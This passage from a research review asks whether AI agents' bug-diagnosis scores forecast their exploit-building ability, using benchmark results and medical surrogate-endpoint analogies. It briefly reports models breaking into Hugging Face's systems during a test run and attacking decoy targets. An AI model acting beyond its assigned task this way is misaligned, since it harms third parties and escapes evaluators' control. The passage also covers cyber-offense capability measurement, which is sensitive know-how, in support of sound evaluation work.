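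These benchmarks were general and did not test exploit building, but they suggest that almost any two tests of language models will correlate positively. One exception is in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where scores for writing short programs and for answering hard general-knowledge questions had a correlation of only 0.04. That figure may be noise, since the paper requires only five models in common for each pair of tests.

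A correlation between triage and exploit building would therefore be unsurprising. An evaluator should ask whether it is stronger than the correlation between exploit building and another skill, such as mathematics. Psychologists call this a test of discriminant validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* adapts it to 56 AI benchmarks. If mathematics scores predict exploit building equally well, triage has no special value as a predictor.

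A model's release date is another rival predictor. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting AI agents' benchmark performance. Some relied directly on release date or training compute, while others first forecast a measure of general ability. Evaluators already have this information for most models, so a triage test is worth running as a predictor only if it improves on these forecasts.

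### Correlates and substitutes

Triage scores can be useful for predicting exploit-building scores even if the link between them comes from a common cause, as long as that cause keeps affecting both. The prediction becomes less reliable when something changes one score but not the other. For example, if a developer trained a model heavily on debugging, its triage score could rise without the model getting any better at building exploits.

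Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades when judging a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome such as survival. In one well-known failure, doctors hoped that using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the trial of these drugs, which enrolled 1,498 patients and ended early because patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on a placebo.

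Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain how a measure can predict how patients will do without predicting how well treatments work. Across 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those with no detectable tumour left after pre-surgery drug treatment suffered relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of the others. But a treatment that made more tumours disappear did not predictably reduce those events. Differences between treatments in how often tumours disappeared explained only 3% of the differences in the later outcome. One possible reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whatever the treatment.

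In AI testing, a bug corresponds to a patient, and a change to the model, such as a new round of training, corresponds to a treatment. An evaluator might find that a model exploits the bugs it diagnoses far more often than the rest, but still needs to know whether changes that raise the triage score also raise the exploit score. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies the medical distinction to tests of AI products and proves that either relationship can hold perfectly when the other is absent.

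Good surrogates exist. In eight trials of drugs for one type of breast cancer, the effect on survival without a relapse explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. But researchers could establish this only by comparing many treatments, and such relationships may not last. In an early analysis of advanced colorectal cancer, the effect on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in the effect on survival. In a later and larger analysis, it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients' growing access to other drugs after their disease worsens can weaken the link. Lee and Brumley similarly report that the type of bug predicted how far public models would get towards an exploit but made little difference for the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

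A benchmark with only a few successful exploits could show a weak correlation even if the true relationship is strong. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true relationship explains 60% of the variation, but ordinary measurement error makes it look like 24%. Schultzberg also warns that a relationship can change unnoticed once people rely on it. If evaluators skipped the exploit test for every model with a low triage score, they would stop collecting the data that could reveal a mistake. Schultzberg recommends still running the full test on a random sample.

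### The argument for triage as a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that rises before the outcome of interest does, by an interval regular enough to act on. The case for treating triage scores this way has four premises:

1. An agent must diagnose a bug before it can build an exploit for it.
2. Diagnosis and exploit building draw on the same reasoning about program state, meaning what the program's memory holds at each moment and how each operation changes it.
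3. Models become good at diagnosis before they become good at exploit building.
4. The delay is long enough, and regular enough from one model to the next, for people to act on.

Premises 3 and 4 would be enough for a warning if we knew they would hold for the next model. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to think they will. Without those reasons, the forecast only extends a past trend.

Premise 1 is plausible because an exploit has to steer the program, and it's hard to steer a fault without knowing how it works. An agent that doesn't realise that the language code in the photo viewer overwrites the picture's height has no reason to choose one code over another. System designers seem to agree. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a system whose agents follow the workflow of human experts. They first reproduce and investigate the bug, then look for primitives, and finally combine them. But a designer's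 choice of this order doesn't prove that it's the only one that works. Lee and Brumley state that each tier of their benchmark "strictly enables the next", but diagnosis is not one of the tiers.

The premise also depends on how much a diagnosis has to include. Bai and colleagues found that root-cause analysis tools variously look for the conditions that trigger the bug, the faulty instruction, or the code change that introduced it. An exploit builder almost certainly needs to control the triggering conditions, but could manage without knowing which change introduced the bug. A triage test that requires a fuller diagnosis is therefore more likely to include something an exploit builder doesn't need.

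The case for premise 2 is that both tasks require the agent to follow data through a running program. An agent diagnoses the photo viewer's crash by working backwards to the faulty length check, and exploits the bug by working forwards from that check to an effect it chooses, using many of the same facts. If the premise is right, training that improves one ability should improve the other, which is what medical researchers want from a surrogate. However, Lee and Brumley describe each step towards an exploit as demanding "different reasoning and different technical skill", which is a reason to doubt the premise.

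Arithmetic gives some support to premise 3. If a model has a 60% success rate at each of the three stages in the product above, it diagnoses 60% of bugs but exploits only 22%. To exploit 60%, it would need a success rate of about 84% at every stage. Exploit scores would therefore lag behind diagnosis scores even if the underlying skills improved at the same pace.

Results from the security firm Forescout also fit this order. In its first round of tests, 55% of models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed at exploit development. A year later, all the models it tested could do the research and half could build working exploits. However, the research task in Forescout's first round was to spot a flaw in a short piece of code, which is much easier than explaining a crash in a large program. Bai and colleagues consider finding a crash's root cause the hardest problem in triage,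 so models might learn to diagnose crashes later than such results suggest.

The best reason to believe premise 4 is that several rates have to rise before exploits become common, and some of them have little to do with diagnosis. A model seems unlikely to learn to get past every mitigation at once. Some developers have relied on a similar delay between a warning sign and the danger. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies explicitly discussed such a "safety buffer".

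Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such a buffer is dependable. The delay might be shorter than the time between tests, so the dangerous ability could appear before the next one. There might be no delay if, for example, a new training method produced both abilities together. Better tools and prompts could also raise both scores at once.

The delay between a model's success at triage and its success at building exploits needs to be regular as much as it needs to be long. Suppose developers need four months after the first success to put safeguards in place. If the delays for three successive models were five, six and seven months, the safeguards would be ready every time. If they were zero, six and twelve months, the average would be the same, but the first model could build exploits four months before the safeguards were ready.

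## Whether an agent must diagnose a bug correctly to exploit it

The first premise is that an agent must diagnose a bug correctly before it can build an exploit for it. A direct test would record an agent's diagnosis of each bug, then compare how often it exploited the bugs it diagnosed correctly with how often it exploited the ones it got wrong. Nobody seems to have published such a test. ExploitGym comes closest, because its agents do part of the diagnosis themselves and its graders check which bug each exploit used.

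### How ExploitGym works

Wang and colleagues collected 898 vulnerabilities: 520 from 161 ordinary open-source projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, the PoC and the description. It does not see the developers' patch unless the tester adds it.

The amount of diagnosis left for the agent depends on the bug description. For some kernel bugs, the description comes from a write-up by someone who had already exploited the bug, with the exploitation details removed, and for others it comes from an automated report and a crash log. The agent therefore knows more than an analyst who has only a crash, but it still has to find out why the PoC works and what else the bug could do.

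Wang and colleagues describe only one run at length, in which GPT-5.4 received a five-line PoC for a V8 bug. The PoC tripped a check in the debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error message in the ordinary version. The agent worked out that the bug depended on the kind of object the code received, not on the particular value in the PoC, before it got the ordinary version to misuse memory. Google's automated testing found the bug after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so that data probably didn't contain the answer. This single successful run shows only that diagnosis can come before exploitation.

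The agent proves that its exploit works by retrieving a "flag", a secret string it can only get through unauthorised code execution. AI judges then read the record of the run and decide whether the exploit used the assigned bug. On 58 runs that human experts had also labelled, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. A judge based on Claude made two mistakes, both times by accepting an exploit of an unrelated bug. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so their counts of exploits that used the assigned bug may be slightly too high.

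The table gives the results from May 2026, when each agent had two hours per bug and the mitigations were off. For the last column, Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with mitigations on.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the assigned bug | By another route | Assigned bug, mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 (31%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 (43%) | 21 |
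| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 (17%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 (58%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 (33%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 (22%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 (64%) | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the assigned bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 13%. Most successes were in ordinary programs. In the kernel, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 bugs and Mythos Preview 12, while no other model exploited more than one. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that newer model's ExploitGym score as 42.4%.

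Mitigations eliminated 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Some of that loss may be chance, since an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second try under the same conditions. But a mitigation doesn't change a bug's root cause, so if the agents understood these bugs well enough to exploit them in the first round, that understanding was often not enough in the second. A correct diagnosis is therefore clearly not sufficient for building an exploit, though it may still be necessary.

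### Exploits through a different bug

The fourth column of the table looks like evidence against the premise, because the two strongest models together captured 159 flags without using the bug they had been given.

Wang and colleagues found two patterns in the records. More often, the agent found a nearby, more powerful flaw while analysing the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the assigned bug could not be exploited and looked for another by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by fuzzing. Some agents may have remembered flaws in old versions of the software, and the judges also reject exploits that copy a published one. So not all 159 flags came from an agent understanding a new bug.

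Agents have also attacked systems outside the assigned program. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts how OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an ExploitGym run in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later test that added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

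Whether any of this refutes the premise depends on how we interpret the premise. Suppose an evaluator assigns an agent the photo viewer's caption overflow. The agent gets the cause wrong, but while reading the caption code it notices that the viewer never checks the length of the photographer's name, and it uses this second bug to take over the viewer. The agent may have understood the second bug correctly, so the case doesn't contradict the claim that an agent must diagnose the bug it exploits.

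It does contradict a stronger claim that an evaluator might want to rely on, that an agent that can't diagnose a given bug can't take over the program containing it. In the invented example of one model and 100 bugs, none of the 20 undiagnosed bugs led to an exploit. If the evaluator had counted programs taken over by any route, that number might not have been zero. A user of the photo viewer cares much more about whether an attacker can take it over than about which bug the attacker used.

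The weaker claim that an agent must be able to diagnose at least some bugs to build exploits still holds, so a model that failed every diagnosis in a varied test would be unlikely to build them. But a low score is much less reassuring than a zero. Suppose an agent can diagnose 20% of bugs and can find ten bugs in a program. If its chances of diagnosing each bug were independent, it would diagnose at least one about 89% of the time. Agents also probably do better on bugs they choose, as they could in Kim and colleagues' Windows study, than on bugs they are given.

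We don't know how well the agents understood the bugs they exploited. An agent that switches to a second flaw after reading the code presumably understands that flaw, but one that found a crash by fuzzing may not know what caused it. ExploitGym's judges decide which bug an exploit used, but they don't grade whether the agent explained it correctly. An exploit built by trial and error could therefore be among the 369 successes on assigned bugs without anyone noticing.

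Most of the data needed to answer this question exist. For each assigned bug, a judge could compare the agent's stated cause with the hidden patch, which would fill in the table of diagnosed and exploited bugs for each model. Testers could also run the benchmark with and without showing agents the patch. If the patch made a large difference, diagnosis would be holding the agents back, but if it made none, they would either have diagnosed the bugs already or not have needed to. Wang and colleagues designed the benchmark to allow this comparison, but their published results all come from runs without the patch.

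### Giving up on a bug

Triage also includes judging whether a bug is exploitable, and there is better evidence that this judgement affects results. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited fewer than half as many assigned bugs as the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had judged the bug unexploitable.

Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each bug, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It averaged 22 minutes on the seven bugs it exploited, so it typically gave up on the others sooner. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Opus 4.6 ran at the maximum reasoning effort and Opus 4.7 did not.

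Some of these verdicts were probably correct, because ExploitGym includes bugs that may be impossible to exploit, and nobody has a complete list of them. In V8, agents did better on bugs that people reported than on bugs that an automated tester found. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people reporting more serious bugs.

A failed run is weak evidence that a bug can't be exploited. GPT-5.5 exploited 29 assigned bugs that Mythos Preview did not, and Mythos Preview exploited 66 that GPT-5.5 did not. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn known Linux kernel bugs into attacks on Android phones, includes three bugs for which people had already published exploits. The agent used up its budget on all three without producing an exploit that passed verification. The researchers suspect that it did not know the necessary techniques, which would be a failure in building the exploit.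 A table of results would not distinguish such a failure from a run that ended because the agent misjudged the bug.

Agents rarely seem to reverse a position they have taken. *Taxi* (2026), an analysis of AI agents auditing code, found that when an agent took a position partway through a run, its final verdict matched that position 90% of the time. Those agents were judging whether code was vulnerable at all, which is a different question from whether a known bug is exploitable, and they may have had good reasons for their early positions. Still, an agent that decides early in a run that a bug is harmless may well not reconsider.

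Lee and Brumley report that experienced exploit researchers also expected some bugs to yield much less than Mythos Preview eventually got from them. In one case, Lee and another specialist had discussed a plan for an exploit and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also recount this case in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

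These errors are the opposite of those in Feng and colleagues' severity test, where the models mostly overrated flaws. But those models were reading reports by people who wanted a high rating, while an exploit agent looks at its own failed attempts.

### What happened when runs went on

A model that stops after a wrong negative verdict might have failed even if it had continued. Testing whether stopping hides ability requires making the same model continue. *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, the November 2026 study that uses ExploitBench's 41 V8 bugs, did this with two openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Each run could last up to 2,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model.

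The agents rarely used all of that budget on their own. DeepSeek stopped early in 97% of runs and MiMo in 93%, despite ExploitBench's instruction not to give up. When the researchers made the agents continue, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.1 to 4.9 of the 16 capabilities and MiMo's from 3.0 to 5.4. In about half of the runs that continued past a first stop, the agent then demonstrated at least one new capability.

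In these long runs, the agents periodically summarised their progress. In 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's, the agent wrote in at least one summary that some capability was impossible. Another language model identified these claims, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 summaries and rated 92% of its labels correct. The researchers then checked whether the agent achieved that capability later in the same run, and compared the result with other runs on the same bug without such a claim.

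| Model | Achieved after the agent declared it impossible | Achieved in runs without that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.6% (43 cases) | 21.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 13.7% (18 cases) | 28.7% |

In 61 cases, an agent did something it had declared impossible. In most of the other cases, it never succeeded within the budget, so stopping would not have changed its result on that capability.

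The researchers also tested a method for managing long runs that treats such verdicts as unproven, using the 21 bugs for which Mythos Preview had achieved code execution in Lee and Brumley's tests. For each bug, they calculated the share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrated in at least one of three runs, counting code execution as all 16. A model's score in this test is the average of those shares across the bugs.

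| Model | Stopping when it chose | Continuing | Continuing with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.3% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 32.4% | 53.3% | 67.0% |

When the models could stop at will, neither achieved code execution on any of the 21 bugs. With the new method, MiMo achieved it on five and DeepSeek on two. MiMo scored 67.0%, higher than GPT-5.5's 58.6% on the same bugs in Lee and Brumley's tests, though GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns. An evaluator who let MiMo stop at will would have reported that it could not take control of V8 through any of these bugs.

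ExploitBench gives agents the developers' patch, so the agents' mistakes here were mostly about exploitability. An agent can evidently know what is wrong with a program and still misjudge what an attacker could do with it.

### Whether the bugs were just harder

Pessimism may accompany failure in these results because hard bugs lead to both, rather than because pessimism causes failure. Some of the results fit this explanation. When DeepSeek continued, it gained an average of 2.4 capabilities on the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, but only 1.2 on the other 20.

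Comparing runs on the same bug removes only part of this problem. One run may get stuck early while another goes well, and the agent is more likely to declare a capability impossible in the run that is stuck. The counting also favours runs without verdicts, because the researchers counted a capability achieved at any time in those runs, but only after the verdict in the others. An agent never declares impossible what it has already done, so this method would produce a gap even if the verdicts had no effect. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* acknowledges that task difficulty or earlier progress may explain the association.

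The best evidence that impossibility verdicts do some harm comes from an experiment in which the researchers removed the part of their method that treats these verdicts as unproven. DeepSeek's average fell from 6.7 capabilities to 6.1, and the number of runs that got beyond V8's sandbox fell from 14 of 63 to 10. This is a small difference in one model. Letting the agents continue at all made a much larger difference, but that could be due to the extra time as much as to overruling a bad judgement.

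The 61 later successes don't depend on any of these comparisons. Each shows that a verdict was wrong and that the model that gave it was able to disprove it. The count is a minimum, because the runs ended at 2,000 turns and other verdicts may also have been wrong.

Other models gained less from being told to continue. Lee and Brumley prompted agents to keep working, up to a limit of 300 turns. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox for 22 bugs instead of 13, but Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 instead of 18. The two models that Wang and colleagues had found stopping early did not benefit. Opus 4.7 built primitives inside the sandbox for 12 bugs with or without the prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro built them for eight instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. So there is no direct evidence yet that these two models would do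 much better if they didn't stop early, although 300 turns may be too few to tell.

Lee and Brumley concluded that the public models lacked reasoning ability rather than time, because failed runs ended with widely varying amounts of the budget unused. But an agent also leaves budget unused when it wrongly decides that a bug is hopeless. The later study shows that some models stop this way when they can still make progress, so unused budget is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit.

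Results from later models also show that many of the bugs were exploitable after all. Across all of Wang and colleagues' runs, including some that lasted six hours, agents exploited 239 of the 898 assigned bugs. GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% would be about 380 bugs if the scoring was the same. OpenAI also reports that Astra legitimately solved some of the ExploitGym tasks that the company describes as the "most difficult or impossible". These results don't show that the models of May 2026 could have exploited the same bugs with more persistence.

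### What a low exploit score can mean

A model may score low because it cannot build exploits, because it misjudged the bugs and stopped, or because the test did not bring out its ability. Refusals also lower a score regardless of ability, and Wang and colleagues recorded 36 by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1. Time limits can lower scores too. Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the bugs in the two-hour test. In a longer test, its successes rose from 127 after two hours to 204 after six, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). (The main experiment's two-hour figure was 157, so the longer test presumably used separate runs.) Extra time helps only some models, since Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

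Wrong verdicts also make it harder to predict exploit building from triage. If models that judge exploitability better also persist longer, their exploit scores will be higher even if they are no better at building exploits. Triage scores would then correlate with exploit scores, but the correlation would weaken once a user ignored the model's verdicts and told it to keep going, as an attacker has good reason to do.

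If a model scores well on diagnosis but close to zero on exploits because it keeps giving up, an evaluator might wrongly take the gap between the scores as a sign that dangerous ability is still some way off. MiMo went from achieving code execution on no bugs to achieving it on five without any change to the model, so running the test differently could close at least part of such a gap. Evaluators could guard against this mistake by recording why each failed run ended and continuing a sample of the runs in which the agent gave up.

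## Where agents fail after triggering a bug

ExploitGym records whether an agent built a working exploit, but not how far failed runs got. Other benchmarks from 2026 record the intermediate stages. In these benchmarks, agents trigger many more bugs than they exploit, and models with similar results at the first stage can differ greatly at later ones.

### From a crash to code execution in V8

In May 2026, Lee and Brumley tested nine models on ExploitBench's 41 V8 bugs. Each model had three runs per bug, each with up to 300 turns, and got credit for any capability it demonstrated in at least one run. V8 ran with its normal mitigations, including a sandbox that isolates the memory holding a web page's data from the rest of the program. In the main experiment, all the models used the same simple software to call tools, and nobody prompted them to keep going.

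The table gives the number of bugs on which each model reached each stage. A model triggered a bug if its input set off a sanitizer or made the vulnerable version of V8 end differently from the fixed version.

| Model | Triggered | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
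| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eight models below Mythos Preview were publicly available at the time. Four of them (Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and Haiku) mostly got no further than triggering bugs. The other four built primitives inside the sandbox on 10 to 16 bugs each but almost never built any outside it. Together, the eight models triggered bugs 135 times, built primitives inside the sandbox 54 times and outside it twice, and never achieved code execution.

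Mythos Preview also failed most often at the sandbox. It escaped on 21 of the 35 bugs where it had a primitive inside the sandbox, or 60%, and then achieved code execution on 18 of the 21. Lee and Brumley's statement that the model shows no boundary between these stages covers only the 21 bugs on which it had already escaped. The drop at the sandbox is larger when counted by run, since 99 runs produced a primitive inside and 41 produced one outside. Cheng and colleagues call the escape a "capability cliff". It was hard for every model tested, and only Mythos Preview managed it often.

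The trigger counts alone would not have predicted the gap in code execution. Mythos Preview had a modest lead in triggering bugs, with 37 to GPT-5.5's 27, but it achieved code execution on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on none. Epoch AI notes that the two models had also performed equally on a range of cyber benchmarks, a result that sceptics cited against Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview.

The first column is only a rough measure of whether a model understood the bug. Many of the developers' patches include a test that exercises the bug, so an agent could sometimes trigger it with little more than the test. Other bugs are hard to trigger in a way the grader can detect. V8 contains a compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code, and a bug there often makes it produce wrong code without causing a crash, so a model might understand the bug and still get no credit.

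The stages do not always come in order either. In one run that Lee and Brumley describe, Mythos Preview had working primitives inside the sandbox before it produced a crash that did not also occur in the fixed version. The instructions also allow agents to pursue a higher capability without first demonstrating the lower ones. A crash is therefore a common but not essential step towards exploiting these bugs.

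Newer models have done much better. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives it a score of 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Opus 5. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 capabilities, according to The Decoder, which would be about 60% on the public leaderboard's scale. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard percentage is the average share of those capabilities that a model demonstrates, so Sol's 78.5% doesn't show how many bugs it fully exploited. But a perfect score requires code execution on all 41 bugs, so Astra shows no gap between triggering and exploiting the bugs in this set.

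### From a crash to a primitive in operating-system kernels

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, used bugs in the Linux and Windows kernels, the part of the operating system that controls everything else. Their benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks based on 40 publicly known bugs. In each task, the agent has to achieve one particular primitive, such as writing a value to an address when the grader chooses both, but doesn't have to build a complete exploit. The grader picks new targets for each run and inspects the kernel's memory itself, so an agent gets no credit for a crash or for claiming success.

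The researchers tested 11 configurations, each pairing a model with agent software (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode). Each agent had one run per task, with at most 200 tool calls for Linux and 300 for Windows. It always received the developers' patch and a description of the bug. In one setting it also received a PoC, and in the other it had to produce its own.

Jang and colleagues report how many tasks reached a crash and how many the agent solved. Dividing the second number by the first gives a conditional success rate, which the table shows for the 25 Linux tasks in the setting without a PoC. Crashes include reports from the kernel's sanitizer, and the crash column includes all the solved tasks.

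| Configuration | Crash | Solved | Solved as a share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini in Codex | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Five others combined | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| All 11 | 101 | 34 | 34% |

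On the 20 Windows tasks, the 11 configurations together reached a crash 18 times and solved three tasks. The Windows agents had no source code, used different tools, and always had to produce a kind of primitive that none of the Linux tasks required, so Windows is not necessarily the harder target.

About a third of the Linux crashes led to a primitive, but the share ranged from zero to two thirds. Some of that range is noise. When Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the 25 Linux tasks with a PoC, it solved between 8 and 13 of them. A gap between 3 and 5 solved tasks therefore means little, but one between 5 and 14 is probably real.

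### Why the ranking can agree when the rates differ

Ranking the configurations by crash count still gives nearly the same order as ranking them by later success. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of two lists and equals 1 when the orders are identical. It is 0.90 between crashes and solved tasks on Linux, and also 0.90 between bugs triggered and primitives built inside the sandbox on ExploitBench.

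Much of this agreement comes from the weakest models, which rarely trigger bugs and never build primitives. Among the six KEX-bench configurations that solved anything, the correlation is 0.67, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. Overlap between the two counts also raises the correlation, since every solved task counts as a crash. If we count only crashes that did not lead to a solution, the correlation across all 11 configurations falls to 0.77. That figure is biased downward, because each task an agent solves is one fewer that it can crash without solving.

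Even a perfect rank correlation would not measure the size of the gaps between configurations. Opus 4.6 reached a crash on 21 tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex on 17, a lead of about a quarter, but Opus solved nearly five times as many tasks, 14 to three. A forecaster who had only the crash counts and assumed that every configuration turned 34% of its crashes into primitives would have predicted seven solved tasks for Opus and six for GPT-5.3-Codex.

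The errors are systematic because stronger models tend both to crash more kernels and to turn a larger share of those crashes into primitives, so solved tasks rise faster than crashes do. The invented example of a model and its successor follows the same pattern, since better primitive building mattered far more there than better diagnosis.

Crash counts are quite useful for identifying which of several models is probably the most dangerous. They are much less useful for determining whether a model can exploit half of a set of bugs, because models with similar crash counts can fall above and below that threshold. On ExploitBench in May 2026, eight of the nine models scored zero for code execution, so there was almost no ranking to predict.

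### What a supplied PoC changes

The two KEX-bench settings work as an experiment on the early stage, because the same configurations attempted the same tasks with and without a PoC. Across Linux and Windows, they succeeded in 37 of 495 attempts without it (7.5%) and 113 of 495 with it (22.8%). On Linux alone, the success rate rose from 12% to 29%. The Linux comparison is cleaner because some of the Windows runs also differed in their prompts or in the service that hosted the model.

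Helping agents with the early stage therefore caused more success at the later stage, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Making a model better at producing PoCs would presumably also make it somewhat better at building primitives.

A PoC also seems to provide more than a crash. Opus 4.6 solved two thirds of the Linux tasks on which it reached a crash by itself. If a PoC only guaranteed the crash, Opus should have solved at most about 17 of the 25 tasks with one, and probably fewer, since the tasks it could not crash alone were presumably harder. It solved 23. On the same assumption, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code would have solved about 12 but solved 19, and GPT-5.4 would have solved seven but solved 12. Jang and colleagues explain that a PoC can reveal which object in memory is involved, how the kernel allocates it, and in what order events must happen. An agent that crashes the kernel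 in its own way may not know all of this.

The benefit varied widely between models. Opus 4.6 went from solving 15 of the 45 tasks to solving 31, while Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code solved none in either setting. A model that can't build primitives gains nothing from an easier start, so the effect of better triage on exploit building depends on how good the model already is at the remaining steps.

Even with a PoC, 382 of the 495 attempts failed. Many of these were by weak models, but all 11 configurations failed one Linux task. Jang and colleagues describe a run on that task without a PoC, in which Opus 4.6 learned to trigger the bug reliably and worked out part of how the kernel was managing the memory. The task was to find where the kernel was located in memory, but the agent tried to do so through the wrong kind of object and made 200 tool calls without getting an address that the grader accepted.

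In a separate study, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 complete, published exploits for 16 Linux bugs and asked it to produce primitives that would pass the grader. The agent produced nine of the 20 primitives that people had already chosen as the best targets for these bugs, plus seven others that also passed. The study partly tested whether the agent could choose the right target, so the result isn't comparable with the main scores. Still, it shows that much work can remain even when the agent has a full solution to a closely related problem.

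### What stops the agents

ExploitBench and KEX-bench show at which stage agents stop, but they show less about why. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama read the records of failed runs to find the reasons. They used 28 challenges from hacking competitions, in which players take over a small program that the organisers have made vulnerable. The agents got no patch and had to find the bug themselves. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts per challenge.

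Two specialists judged how far each failed run got. The table counts the challenges on which at least one attempt reached each stage. An "address leak" means getting the running program to reveal where something is in its memory. An attacker usually needs one when the program's memory addresses change each time it starts.

| Stage | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 | 26 |
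| Produced a PoC | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked an address | 15 | 18 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 | 16 |

Both agents found and triggered almost every bug, so the early stages showed little difference between them, but Codex solved five more challenges than Claude Code. Claude Code lost 11 challenges between the proof of concept and the address leak, and only four after that. Codex built a primitive on one more challenge than it leaked an address on, so the leak is not always essential, but it was a major obstacle for both agents.

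Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is hidden runtime state, meaning facts about the running program that can't be learned from its code. In the photo viewer, the hidden state is the memory layout at the moment of the overflow, which can change from run to run even though the root cause stays the same.

On one challenge, triggering the bug also damaged the program's records of which memory was free. Claude Code triggered the bug correctly, but every later step failed. It never worked out that its first step had caused the damage, and it kept retrying the same approach. It had diagnosed the original bug but failed to diagnose this new problem. Exploit builders have to keep explaining unexpected behaviour, which is some support for the premise that triage and exploit building use the same kind of reasoning. The failure also suggests that a triage test would predict exploit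 building better if it covered the state of memory during the run as well as the faulty line of code.

Agents also often failed by skipping steps, trying to go straight from the bug to the final goal. In one case, Codex gained control over where the program would jump next but had not leaked an address, so it had nowhere useful to send the program. It had to redesign the exploit and ran out of time.

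Long chains of dependent steps are difficult for agents partly because fixing one step can break another. *POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked this on 55 competition challenges of the same kind by checking whether each revision of a model's exploit achieved more in the target program than the previous version. Of 447 revisions, 34 (7.6%) made progress, 380 made no meaningful difference, and 32 lost something that had worked before.

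The third explanation is that agents get little feedback between the crash and the finished primitive. An agent trying to reproduce a crash finds out immediately whether it has succeeded, but one trying to arrange memory in a particular way may see the same output whether it is nearly right or completely wrong. In 114 of 157 runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model sent input to the program but never established that the input had the intended effect.

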